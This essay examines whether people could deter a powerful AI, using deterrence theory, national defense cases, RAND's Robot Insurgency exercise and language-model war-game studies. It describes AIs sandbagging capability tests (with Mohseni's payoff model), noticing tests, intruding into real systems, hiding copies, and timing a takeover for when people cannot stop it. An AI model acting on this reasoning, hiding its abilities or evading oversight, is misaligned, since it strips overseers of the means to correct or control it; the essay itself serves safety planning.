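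People might also keep their secret plans on systems that the AI runs, such as their email, calendars and archives, where it could read them. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports growing uncertainty about how much states are building AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons.

Physical concealment can still work surprisingly well. American inspectors visited Dimona but never found the underground plant that made plutonium for bombs. According to a 2024 Israeli documentary that CNN cites, officials walled off the elevator before the inspectors arrived. Even now, researchers can see new construction at Dimona in satellite images but cannot tell what it is for. But American intelligence had recognized Dimona as a nuclear site within months of the helicopter flight, so Israel hid the details of the site for much longer than its nuclear purpose.

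Bluffs would probably be the least effective option against an AI. A real shutdown system needs equipment, training and operators, and an AI that found none of these would soon stop believing the system existed. The larger a hidden stockpile is, the more traces it leaves, and an AI that finds it can attack it or plan around it.

If an AI had better information about its opponents, that would also help people with a real and robust deterrent. They would not have to persuade the AI if it could check for itself that thousands of hand-operated breakers existed and that their crews meant to use them.

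### What would stay uncertain

According to standard quantum physics, some events are unpredictable however much an observer knows. People could build a device that responds to an attack by taking a reading from a radioactive sample and cutting the power with a probability of 20%. Even if they published the complete design, the AI could not predict the result, so it would still face an expected loss of 200 in the example above.

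The device would have to take its reading after the attack began, because an earlier result would be one more secret for the AI to find. It could not get its random numbers from ordinary software, which usually generates them by a formula, because an AI that learned the starting value could calculate the rest. The device would also have to survive the attack. A false alarm would cause a shutdown only a fifth of the time, which is an advantage over a device that always cuts the power.

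Decisions that nobody has made yet are also hard to steal. If a president has not decided whether to retaliate, no document records her decision. But an AI that had read years of her messages might predict her choice well. If it put the chance of retaliation at 3%, it would expect to lose only 30 and would attack. It might also influence her choice, for example by controlling which advice reached her first.

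People could combine the two by drawing lots after an attack to decide who would give the order. If 200 of 1,000 eligible officials would retaliate, the AI would face a 20% risk of retaliation even if it could predict perfectly what each official would do. It could lower that risk only by changing many officials' minds or by interfering with the draw.

### When the AI hides its strength

People would be just as unsure about the AI. Goldstein argues that its strength would be unusually hard to judge, because researchers understand little of how AI systems reach decisions, and because systems can behave unexpectedly in conditions they weren't tested in. An AI might also fight mainly over information and networks, and act far faster than any human commander.

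This uncertainty need not cause a war if both sides estimate roughly the same odds, but Goldstein expects them to disagree because they will analyze evidence differently. Bluffs are also more likely to work when nobody has a reliable estimate to check them against. He recommends measuring AI capabilities more carefully and designing AIs to analyze information similarly to how people do.

Better tests may not be enough if the AI can choose how well to do on them. Mohseni studies this in a game where an AI is either highly capable or not and, independently, either aligned or misaligned. A capable AI can show its ability or hide it at some loss to itself. People see the result, then either halt the AI or let it continue. They would halt an AI they knew was highly capable, because the danger that it was misaligned would outweigh the benefit if it was aligned.

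Let *V* be what the AI gains by continuing and *η* (eta) the chance that testers catch it hiding. If highly capable AIs are not too common, all of them hide their ability whenever

cost of hiding < (1 − *η*) × *V*

If continuing is worth 100 and testers catch 30% of those that hide, an AI will pay any cost below 70.

People may let an AI that looks weak continue even when they know it may be hiding its abilities. Suppose a weak AI is worth 10 to them, a capable aligned one 50, and a capable misaligned one −100, and that 40% of capable AIs are misaligned. A capable AI is then worth −10 on average, so people halt any they recognize. If 20% of AIs are capable, people would average 8 per AI when tests reveal true ability. With hiding, they would average 6.6, which is still better than halting every AI. They would stop trusting a weak test result only if more than about 59% of AIs were capable.

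In Mohseni's model, aligned AIs also hide because they too want to keep running, so catching an AI hiding would not show that it was misaligned. This result depends on the assumption that hiding lowers the payoff of both kinds of AI equally. An aligned AI that strongly objected to deceiving people might let them halt it, and hiding would then be a sign of misalignment.

Researchers have already induced language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests. Recent models also often suspect they are being tested, which makes it harder to know whether they would behave the same way outside a test.

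Mohseni advises against halting AIs for their capability alone, since this gives every capable AI a reason to hide. People could instead offer honest AIs something better, such as continuing to work under close supervision. Suppose an AI that hides has a 70% chance of avoiding detection and receiving 100, is halted and receives nothing if caught, and has its payoff reduced by 10 either way. Hiding is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, so an AI that valued supervised work at 65 would reveal its ability. People could safely make this offer only if their supervision worked on a highly capable AI.

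Hiding has a drawback for the AI as well, because strength that people do not know about cannot deter them. They might attack the AI, or refuse a deal they would have accepted if they had known how strong it was. An AI that wanted to deter people would therefore have to reveal its strength eventually, and the safest time for the AI to do so would be after people could no longer stop it.

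## Making an attack fail instead of punishing it

If people can't judge an AI's strength or goals, they also can't be sure what punishment it would mind. Deterrence by denial requires less knowledge, because an AI has a reason not to try to take something if the attempt would probably fail, whatever else it fears.

### Why denial can suit a weaker party

Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, distinguished two uses of military force: deterrence, which means persuading an enemy not to attack, and defense, which means limiting the damage if the enemy attacks anyway. Missiles aimed at an enemy's cities mostly deter, because firing them after an invasion would do little to limit the damage. Mines off a beach do both, since they can still sink landing ships if they fail to deter an attack.

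Denial also doesn't require the defender to make a suicidal threat. Soldiers whose country is under attack have an obvious reason to shoot at the invaders, so the attacker has less reason to hope that they won't. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) adds that a defender can demonstrate its defenses in exercises, while a willingness to punish is harder to demonstrate. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) notes that small states have favored denial. Unlike a tripwire force, the defending force has to be strong enough to hurt the invader on the spot.

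The political scientist John Mearsheimer studied when such defenses deter. In acTVism's *Episode 1 Origins of the War In Ukraine* (2026), he explains that an attacker can try to win quickly, wear its opponent down, or seize a little territory and defend it. Deterrence fails when the attacker thinks it can win quickly, and usually holds when it expects a long war of attrition. Germany's attack on France in 1940 is one of his main cases. German generals resisted Hitler's early plans, which seemed likely to repeat the stalemate of the First World War. They became more willing once they had a plan to send tanks through the Ardennes forest, and France fell in six weeks.

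However, a very weak party may gain little from denial. In a model by Keisuke Nakao, weaker parties rely only on punishment, while roughly equal ones concentrate on denial. This is because a small army adds little to the chance of repelling a large one, but each extra missile aimed at a city does about as much harm as the last.

Suppose an attacker with a strength of 10 wants a prize worth 100, and the chance that the defense holds is the square of the defender's strength divided by the sum of both sides' squared strengths. Two units of defense then reduce the attacker's expected gain by about 4, and ten units reduce it by 50. If each unit is spent on retaliation instead and does 4 of harm, two units reduce the gain by 8 and ten reduce it by 40. The weaker defender therefore does better with retaliation, while the defender who matches the attacker's strength does better with defense. This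 suggests that people facing a vastly superior AI might get little from defense unless they had an advantage comparable to a sea or a mountain range.

### What a defender can change

Suppose a prize is worth 100 to an attacker, and an attack uses resources worth 40 whether or not it succeeds. With a 90% chance of success, the attacker expects to gain 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50. If the defender cuts that chance to 30%, the attacker expects to lose 10. The defender can also make the attack require more resources or make the prize less valuable.

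| What the defender does | Chance of success | Prize | Cost of attacking | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Makes the attack likely to fail | 30% | 100 | 40 | −10 |
| Makes the attack more expensive | 90% | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Spoils the prize | 90% | 40 | 40 | −4 |
| Does some of each | 70% | 80 | 60 | −4 |

Strategists call a mixture of these measures porcupine defense, because a porcupine could not beat a bear but is painful to eat. The defender buys many cheap weapons instead of a few expensive ones and spreads them out so that no single strike can destroy them all. It also trains civilians, stores supplies and prepares to wreck whatever the invader wants.

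Cheap weapons can destroy much more expensive ones. In April 2022 Ukraine sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, with two missiles fired from land. Suppose each missile costs $1.5 million and the ship $750 million. If the ship's defenses stop 19 out of 20 missiles and two hits will sink it, the defending country needs about 40 missiles, which cost $60 million, or 8% of the price of the ship. But attackers can buy cheap weapons too. Russia has sent large numbers of inexpensive drones against Ukraine, which has sometimes had to shoot them down with far more expensive missiles.

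### Taiwan's arguments over money

Taiwan is the usual candidate for a porcupine defense. A Chinese invasion force would have to cross about 100 miles of sea and land on one of the few suitable beaches. Supporters of the strategy want Taiwan to buy mines, drones and truck-mounted missiles that could sink the invading ships on the way. Taiwan's armed forces have also wanted fighter jets and large warships, which are more useful for meeting Chinese patrols in peacetime but would be obvious targets at the start of a war.

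Taiwan's politicians argued over spending for much of 2026. President Lai Ching-te's party does not control parliament, and the opposition says it wants to prevent waste. The cabinet proposed a special defense budget of NT$1.25 trillion (US$38.7 billion) over eight years, but lawmakers capped it at NT$780 billion (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support*). In August they passed the annual budget after a record delay. The Straits Times' *Taiwan passes annual budget after long delay, including drone spending* (2026) reported that the money for drones was not cut.

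The dispute then moved to a six-year, NT$240 billion plan to buy Taiwanese-made drones. Lawmakers adopted the opposition's version of the bill, which left the plan uncertain, according to Chuang's *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement plan in limbo* (2026). On 3 September the cabinet renewed its request for NT$145.7 billion for drones and air defenses, which lawmakers had rejected, Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026) reported. China can follow these debates, and it won't be deterred by drones that Taiwan has not bought.

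China could also blockade Taiwan instead of landing troops. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could cause severe shortages. Missiles that can sink a landing fleet would be less useful against ships that stayed far from the coast, and Taiwan would have to rely on its stockpiles.

### Finland's shelters and Switzerland's tunnels

Finland has prepared for a long emergency. Its wartime army numbers 280,000, and about 900,000 of its 5.6 million people are in the reserve. AFP's *Finland says to raise reservist age to 65* (2025) reported that the reserve would reach about a million by 2031. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Preparedness in their blood* describes about 50,500 civilian shelters with room for 4.8 million people. One is a public swimming pool in Helsinki that can become a shelter for almost 4,000 people within hours.

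Finnish officials and companies also meet in 27 industry committees to look for hidden dependencies. For example, Finland purifies drinking water with a chemical that is normally a by-product of the cellulose industry, so a halt in paper production could threaten the water supply. The country has agreements with alternative suppliers. The National Emergency Supply Agency (2026) describes stockpiles as a way to buy time while businesses change their production. In a war, the agency expects Finland to choose equipment it can repair at home over the cheapest option.

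Nobody can say how much these preparations have deterred Russia, which may not have wanted to attack. Finland has also had NATO's protection since 2023.

During the Second World War, Switzerland planned to withdraw its army into the Alps and block the railway tunnels that connected Germany and Italy, so that an invader would gain the country without the route through it. According to Farquet's *Neutral Switzerland, Summer 1940*, the Axis powers did not invade partly because they wanted to preserve this route, and partly because of Germany's wider strategy and Italy's hesitation. The plan would have left most Swiss people undefended, since they lived in the lowlands. IamExpat's *Switzerland looks to revive its once-secret bunker network* reports that Switzerland kept some border bridges ready to blow up until 2014.

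In 2021 the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan should similarly threaten to destroy its chip factories. But a threat to destroy something deters only an attacker that wants it, and China claimed Taiwan long before the island had any chip factories. The threat might work better against an AI that still relied on those factories, though people need them too.

### What the war in Ukraine has shown

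In February 2022 Russian leaders expected to take Kyiv within days, as did many Western analysts. Ukraine's defenses failed to deter Russia because its leaders thought they could win quickly, which is the reason Mearsheimer's theory gives. Small Ukrainian units with portable anti-tank missiles then helped stop the advance on the capital. Ukraine had almost no navy left, but its missiles and sea drones later drove much of Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea.

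Ukraine's defenses failed to deter the attack but saved the state, an outcome consistent with Snyder's distinction between deterrence and defense. Even so, Russia still occupied about a fifth of the country. Ukraine might have done better if Russia had known beforehand how well Ukrainians would fight, which is an argument for demonstrating defenses openly.

The war has also made civilian services part of the defense. In October 2026, Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency said the war had shown how important it is to keep everyday life running in a long crisis.

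### What an AI-resistant society would look like

An AI would gain less by taking over computers if people could manage without them for a while. A town's water company could prepare in several ways:

- **Hardened controls.** The company keeps its pump controls off the internet and limits who can change them.
- **Manual fallbacks.** Crews can open the valves by hand, and enough of them live nearby to do so.
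- **Offline records.** Staff keep paper maps of the pipes and copies of the control settings on disks that are not connected to anything.
- **Different suppliers.** The company can buy chemicals and spare parts from several firms, and its backup pumps do not use the same software as its main ones.
- **Practiced recovery.** Once a year, staff rebuild the control system on blank machines and time how long it takes.

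Manual fallbacks have already worked against human hackers. In December 2015 a cyberattack cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies. Crews restored power within hours by driving to substations and operating the breakers by hand. A company that had removed its manual controls, or dismissed the people who knew how to use them, would have struggled to do the same.

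The fictional *Scenario on the use of military force against Finland* (2026), from Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency, illustrates what else could fail in a war. It begins with faults in the electricity grid, some of which seem to have required help from insiders. Malware destroys control systems. Banks can still pay one another, but their customers have trouble using cards and online banking. More than 20,000 foreign workers leave, many of them specialists needed for repairs. The National Emergency Supply Agency (2026) reported that nearly 100 officials and logistics company representatives practiced with the scenario in April 2026.

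Even Finland's preparedness has gaps. A survey in the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finns rely on guidelines, information and support from loved ones* (2026) found that fewer than half of Finns know what to do if information networks fail. Finland's system is also organized by sector, and it had trouble with the Covid-19 pandemic, which affected every sector at once. A large AI attack would probably also affect every sector at once.

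How much these measures help depends on what an AI has to disable. Suppose it can take control only by disabling power, communications and payments together, with an independent 90% chance of disabling each. Its chance of success is then 73%, so with the prize of 100 and the cost of 40 it expects to gain 33. If manual fallbacks cut each chance to 50%, its chance of success falls to 12.5% and it expects to lose 27.5. But if losing any one of the three services would make people give in, the AI would still have an 87.5% chance of success even with the fallbacks. People therefore need to be able to live without each service until they can restore it. A city with five days of stored water and crews who can restart the pumps in three has little reason to surrender when an AI cuts off the supply.

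Fallbacks would also make a threat to shut down an AI more believable, because people would lose less by carrying it out. But an AI that expected to be deleted anyway might attack before the fallbacks were ready.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tested how American officials might respond if such an attack caught them unprepared. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts, played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.

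The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

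Above all, participants wanted to know who had attacked them, because the best responses to China and to a rogue AI were incompatible. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. An AI that could make its attack look Chinese might therefore turn the two countries against each other when they most needed to cooperate.

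Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting infrastructure and military communications and isolating datacenters that the attacker might have entered. But participants in every run doubted that the government could shut down dangerous machines on a large scale. It would need to know where they were and get help from the companies that made and ran them. Some participants thought off-switches would have to be built into the hardware. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and communication channels that the AI had not compromised.

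Some participants thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others worried that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario.

That is a reason to prepare early, but not strong evidence about whether preparation would work. The scenario was written in advance, so the AI could not adapt to what participants did. Participants also had none of the backups they asked for, and the exercise began after deterrence had failed. Smith and colleagues suggest running it again with better-protected infrastructure, which would test denial more directly.

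### What good security practice can stop

Evidence from real attacks is more encouraging. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, but said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents exploited familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys, but found them much faster than people would.

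During security tests in the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real systems outside the tests, without anyone intending it. Most of them used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords or keys (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Ordinary precautions might have stopped many of these intrusions too.

But the NCSC was describing attacks it had noticed, mostly by people using cheap and widely available tools. A week later it warned of a significant step up in AI capabilities. Two models had solved the hardest hacking test Britain's AI Security Institute had built, even though nobody had planted a flaw for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A defense that stops nearly all of today's attacks could still fail against a method nobody has thought of, just as French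 defenses failed in the Ardennes.

An AI may also be able to keep trying, because it may lose almost nothing in a failed break-in, whereas a country can lose its army in a failed invasion. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. People would have to make each failure set the AI back, for example by detecting attempts and shutting down the copies responsible. The NCSC says today's attack tools are easy to detect, but warns that future ones may not be.

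### When defenders need AI themselves

People may need AI to find and repair flaws quickly enough. In every run of Robot Insurgency, some participants wanted AI-enabled defenses. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* reports that Britain is developing Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive AI agents. If the AI that repairs a power company's software is also the one people want to deter, it could leave a flaw to exploit later. A different AI could check the repairs, though it might miss the same flaws or cooperate with the first.

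Defenders also cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks ideas for autonomous defenses are not mature enough to rely on. A defensive program that crashes a hospital's computers causes the harm it was supposed to prevent, while an attacker may not care if its own program crashes them. Manual fallbacks are useful partly because people can keep them without trusting any AI with their defense.

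### Attacks that do not need an occupation

An army that invades Finland has to hold roads and towns, where people with rifles can resist it. A superior AI might not need to hold territory. If its only goal were to keep running, people would have to keep it out of nearly every computer where it could hide a copy. If its goal were to kill people, it might release an engineered virus. Protected power stations would not stop the virus, though stores of food and protective equipment would help people survive it.

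A porcupine defense would also do nothing if people gradually handed over control themselves, because they would be letting the AI in.

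## Judging whether deterrence works

Punishment and denial both depend on an attacker that weighs what it would gain against what it would lose. Rational deterrence theory starts from this assumption, and political scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether leaders in real crises behave as the theory predicts. No AI has faced a real threat of this kind, so most of the evidence comes from states.

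### What the theory predicts

In the classical theory, a challenger decides whether to attack, and a defender decides whether to fight back. *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett, 1984) models the challenger as weighing the prize against the chance of resistance and the losses it would cause, as in the basic condition. Anything that makes resistance look more likely should therefore make an attack less likely.

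Huth and Russett accepted that few if any politicians put firm numbers on their choices, but thought that rough judgments of more and less would be enough for deterrence theory to hold. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal defended the theory on similar grounds in 1989, arguing that it predicts what leaders do rather than what they think, so evidence that a leader was angry or confused does not refute it. They also objected that the theory's critics mostly studied cases in which deterrence had failed, which cannot by themselves show how well deterrence works.

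### Two counts of the same crises

Huth and Russett studied 54 crises from 1900 to 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third state threatened to defend the target. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties with the target, and when the local military balance favored the defender. A formal alliance, the overall military balance, nuclear weapons and the defender's firmness in earlier crises made no systematic difference.

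Their revised 1988 list had 58 cases going back to 1885, and they judged that deterrence had succeeded in 34 of them, or 59% (Fearon 2002, *Selection Effects and Deterrence*). Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein then reviewed 67 cases from the two versions of the list. They accepted only 10 as genuine tests of deterrence and counted at most two successes.

The two pairs of researchers agreed on the definition of deterrence but not on how to recognize it. Huth and Russett included a challenger if some of its leaders were at least considering force and this left visible traces, such as troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted historical evidence that the challenger meant to attack and the defender meant to resist. In their view, Germany never seriously considered attacking France over Morocco in 1911, and Iraq's threat to Kuwait in 1961 was probably a bluff.

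Even their two successes were doubtful. Egypt's attempt to deter Israel from attacking Syria in 1967 worked only briefly. In the other case, the United States warned Turkey in 1964 not to invade Cyprus. Huth and Russett pointed out that it had threatened to suspend aid, not to fight, so the case did not meet their own definition.

Neither approach is obviously right. Troops can move for many reasons, but Huth and Russett complained that Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules for judging intentions, so knowing the outcome could influence the judgment. Fearon adds that many crises end in a bargain. If a challenger threatens war and settles for a small concession, the defender may have avoided a much larger one by making its own threat. Huth and Russett counted large concessions made under threat as failures, including those at Munich in 1938. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*,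 a later study of the years 1895 to 1985, treats compromise as an outcome between success and failure.

What makes deterrence work is not settled either. Signorino and Tarar (2006) used a statistical model in which each side anticipates the other's choices. They found that nuclear weapons and alliances do affect those choices, which contradicts some earlier results.

### Leaders who misread the signals

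Lebow and Stein thought deterrence failed so often for psychological reasons. Leaders who feel they have to act, because of trouble at home or decline abroad, tend to convince themselves that the other side will give way. They then ignore its warnings or react to them with anger. Lebow saw this in the Falklands in 1982, when Argentina's military rulers, under pressure at home, persuaded themselves that Britain would not fight for the islands. He concluded that improving the theory would not help, because deterrence is an inherently flawed strategy.

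The outbreak of the First World War shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. German leaders received several hints in July 1914 that Britain might fight, and discounted them. Even in early August they thought Britain might stay out. Fearon argues that some doubt was reasonable, although it looks like wishful thinking. The British government was preoccupied with the danger of civil war in Ireland, and it had an obvious reason to sound more willing to fight than it was.

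Germany's leaders also judged Russia fairly accurately. According to his assistant, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg thought a local war between Austria and Serbia and a continental war against Russia and France were about equally likely. He went ahead anyway. Clearer warnings from Russia would probably not have stopped him, because he had already accepted the risk.

### Why threats fail most often in crises

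General deterrence works when a state makes no threat because it expects resistance. Immediate deterrence begins after a state has made a threat, when the defender tries to stop it from going further. Huth and Russett's data cover only immediate deterrence, and Fearon argues that this limit makes strong commitments look weak.

Suppose 100 states would like to take something from a neighbor that a great power might defend. Ninety are opportunists who will back down at any sign of war, and ten are determined. If the great power seems uninterested, all 100 make a threat. When it then mobilizes its army, the opportunists back down and the other ten attack. But suppose the great power's commitment is obvious from the start, and this keeps all the opportunists and half of the determined states from making a threat. The other five took the risk of war into account before making theirs, so they attack.

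| | Commitment looked weak beforehand | Commitment looked strong beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| States that make a threat | 100 | 5 |
| Back down when the defender mobilizes | 90 | 0 |
| Attack | 10 | 5 |
| Success rate among crises | 90% | 0% |

The strong commitment halves the number of attacks, but a researcher who counts only crises will find that it always fails. Fearon thinks this kind of selection partly explains the low success rate that Lebow and Stein found for deterrence. They kept only the cases in which both sides looked serious, and the challengers in those cases were the hardest to deter.

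He finds the same pattern in two German crises. In 1903 Germany used warships to make Venezuela pay its debts, expecting no trouble from the United States. Germany agreed to arbitration after the Americans gathered a large fleet in the Caribbean, though President Roosevelt probably would not have gone to war. Russia's threats in 1914 were much more believable but failed.

Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, tested the idea on the 58 cases. As he expected, the defender's deterrent threats tended to fail when its interest in the target had been clear before the crisis, though one variable did not fit. A study cited by Huth and Russett gives more direct evidence of general deterrence. It found that small states with a great-power ally were less likely to be threatened. When they were threatened, war was also less likely, which we would not expect from the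 simple example above.

The same selection would affect any crisis with an AI. Suppose people had clearly threatened to shut down any AI that copied itself without permission, and one copied itself anyway. That AI probably expected to get away with it or did not much mind being shut down, so repeating the threat more forcefully would achieve little. The threat might still have deterred many other AIs, but nobody could count them.

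### What 81 quiet years can show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. People often take this as proof that deterrence works, but it leaves room for a surprisingly high risk. If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 3.6% every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through all 81 years without one. The usual test, at 95% confidence, therefore cannot rule out a risk of that size. (A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of quiet years, gives 3.7%.)

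| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one attack in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 84% |

The quiet years are most likely if the annual risk is small, but they would hardly be surprising even if it were 1%, which would be alarming over a lifetime. The table also assumes that the risk is the same every year, though it was presumably much higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in most other years.

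Even if the risk has been tiny, deterrence may not be the reason. Leaders may never have wanted to attack, or may have thought nuclear weapons too horrible to use. *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), from the Dutch research institute HCSS, lists this problem of "the dog that didn't bark" among seven common mistakes in judging deterrence. Another is failing to say exactly what behavior a threat is supposed to prevent. For example, American nuclear weapons may have deterred an attack on Berlin without affecting the war in Vietnam.

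Five years without an attempted AI takeover would be even weaker evidence that deterrence works, since by the same test a yearly risk of 45% would still be compatible with it. The first years would also be the least informative, because an AI too weak to win would have a reason to wait whether or not people had threatened it. A million copies of one model would not count as a million separate tests, since they might all be waiting for the same opportunity.

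### Whether an AI would respond to threats

A capable AI might fit deterrence theory better than human leaders do, because it could follow more signals at once and would have no voters or generals to placate. But its choices could still be hard to predict, even if it calculates well. It might not mind losing a copy of itself, or might mind retraining more than destruction. People could then threaten the wrong thing, and the AI would correctly calculate that it should go ahead with what they were trying to prevent.

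Three researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory doubt that deterrence would work at all on a powerful AI outside human control. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, they argue that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change its behavior. They think an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share the incentives that deterrence relies on, and that the usual penalties may no longer affect it.

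The economist Henry Thompson disagrees, arguing in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* that an AI with alien goals would respond to incentives even without human fears. Economists have used the same reasoning to explain cooperation among ants and termites, which presumably do not think about punishment. An AI whose goal is paperclips has a reason to avoid anything that would leave it with fewer. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) had argued earlier, in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, that threats could deter any AI able to understand the consequences of its actions.

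Thompson's reply is persuasive for an AI that plans how to reach a goal, but weaker for one that ignores the future or misbehaves out of a habit it picked up in training. The reply also doesn't answer the Los Alamos researchers' point about lost leverage, because even a perfectly rational AI will ignore a threat that can't harm it. Whether people can deter an AI probably depends less on how rational it is than on whether they can still do something it wants to avoid.

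The Los Alamos researchers also point out that companies train AI on public discussions of how to detect and stop misbehaving AI. They compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans. Such training would weaken bluffs more than real deterrents.

### Language models in simulated crises

To test how AI systems handle threats, researchers have begun having language models play national leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran war games among invented countries, using models that are now long out of date. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

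In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, based loosely on the Cold War superpowers. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced a move and secretly chose their actual move, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

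At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks that Payne examined, and the figure fell to 18% once a side had used tactical weapons. The few threats that succeeded came from sides that had already shown they would follow through. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

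All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, which a rule simulating accidents escalated to all-out war.

Deadlines greatly changed GPT-5.2's behavior. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it held back while they escalated. When the game had a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight games. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint were unprepared. A model that seems cautious in one test may therefore behave very differently in a situation where it would lose by waiting.

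### Why these games are weak evidence

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a side that gained enough won the game. Conceding meant losing, while a nuclear war harmed nobody outside the game. Some scenarios also included a warning that a side's opportunity might not come again. Every game began mid-crisis, so the models could not show general deterrence by leaving each other alone. Many of their threats were also attempts to make an opponent retreat, and such compellent threats often fail between states too.

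In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for single decisions and got much more restrained answers. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios and 75 on other nuclear questions, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

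The two results are less contradictory than they look. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players together made about 31 choices per game. Even a 2% chance of nuclear use at each choice would lead to nuclear use in about 47% of games. The rest of the gap may come from the rules, the deadlines or the choice of models.

Other studies suggest that models' answers can vary a lot even when the setup changes little or not at all. When Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea, but only 10% when advising the United States. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a test based on a strategy game, nuclear weapons decided 85% of all matches but 78% of those played under later rules, which made conventional attacks easier. *Don't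 Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes models that refused to discuss a nuclear strike until the researchers presented it as a move in a board game. The models' advice also changed with the language they reasoned in.

A more basic problem is that the threats in these games are aimed at an imaginary country. A language model may play a reckless president because its training data includes accounts of reckless presidents. Its behavior in the games is therefore little evidence of what it would do if people threatened its own goals.

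### What better tests would look like

A better test would give an AI an incentive to cheat and a penalty that lowers its own score. Suppose it earns 60 points for doing a programming task honestly and 100 for cheating, but gets nothing if inspectors catch it cheating. Cheating has the higher expected score when the chance of getting caught is below 40%. Researchers could tell the AI that the chance is 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%, choosing the figure at random for each run and then inspecting at that rate.

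If the AI cheated much less above 40%, that would be evidence that it responds to threats. If it cheated equally often at every rate, it either did not believe the threat or did not care about the points. If it never cheated, that would be reassuring, but researchers could not tell whether the threat had deterred it. They could also replace the points with computing time or continued operation to find out what the AI minds losing.

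War games would be more useful if they started in peacetime and let each side leave the other alone. Researchers could run the same game with and without a threat, which historians cannot do. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the possible answers, changing the countries and letting models reject all the options. They also want experts to answer the same questions for comparison. In a 2024 war game about a conflict between the US and China, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

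Even an AI that behaved well in all of 1,000 independent runs could still have a 0.3% chance of misbehaving on each run. At that rate, an AI that did a million similar tasks a day would misbehave about 3,000 times a day.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, so researchers could hide their checks in the AI's ordinary work, where the AI would have more trouble telling them apart from real opportunities to misbehave. But an AI that wanted people to rely on a weak threat could pretend to fear it whenever it thought someone might be watching.
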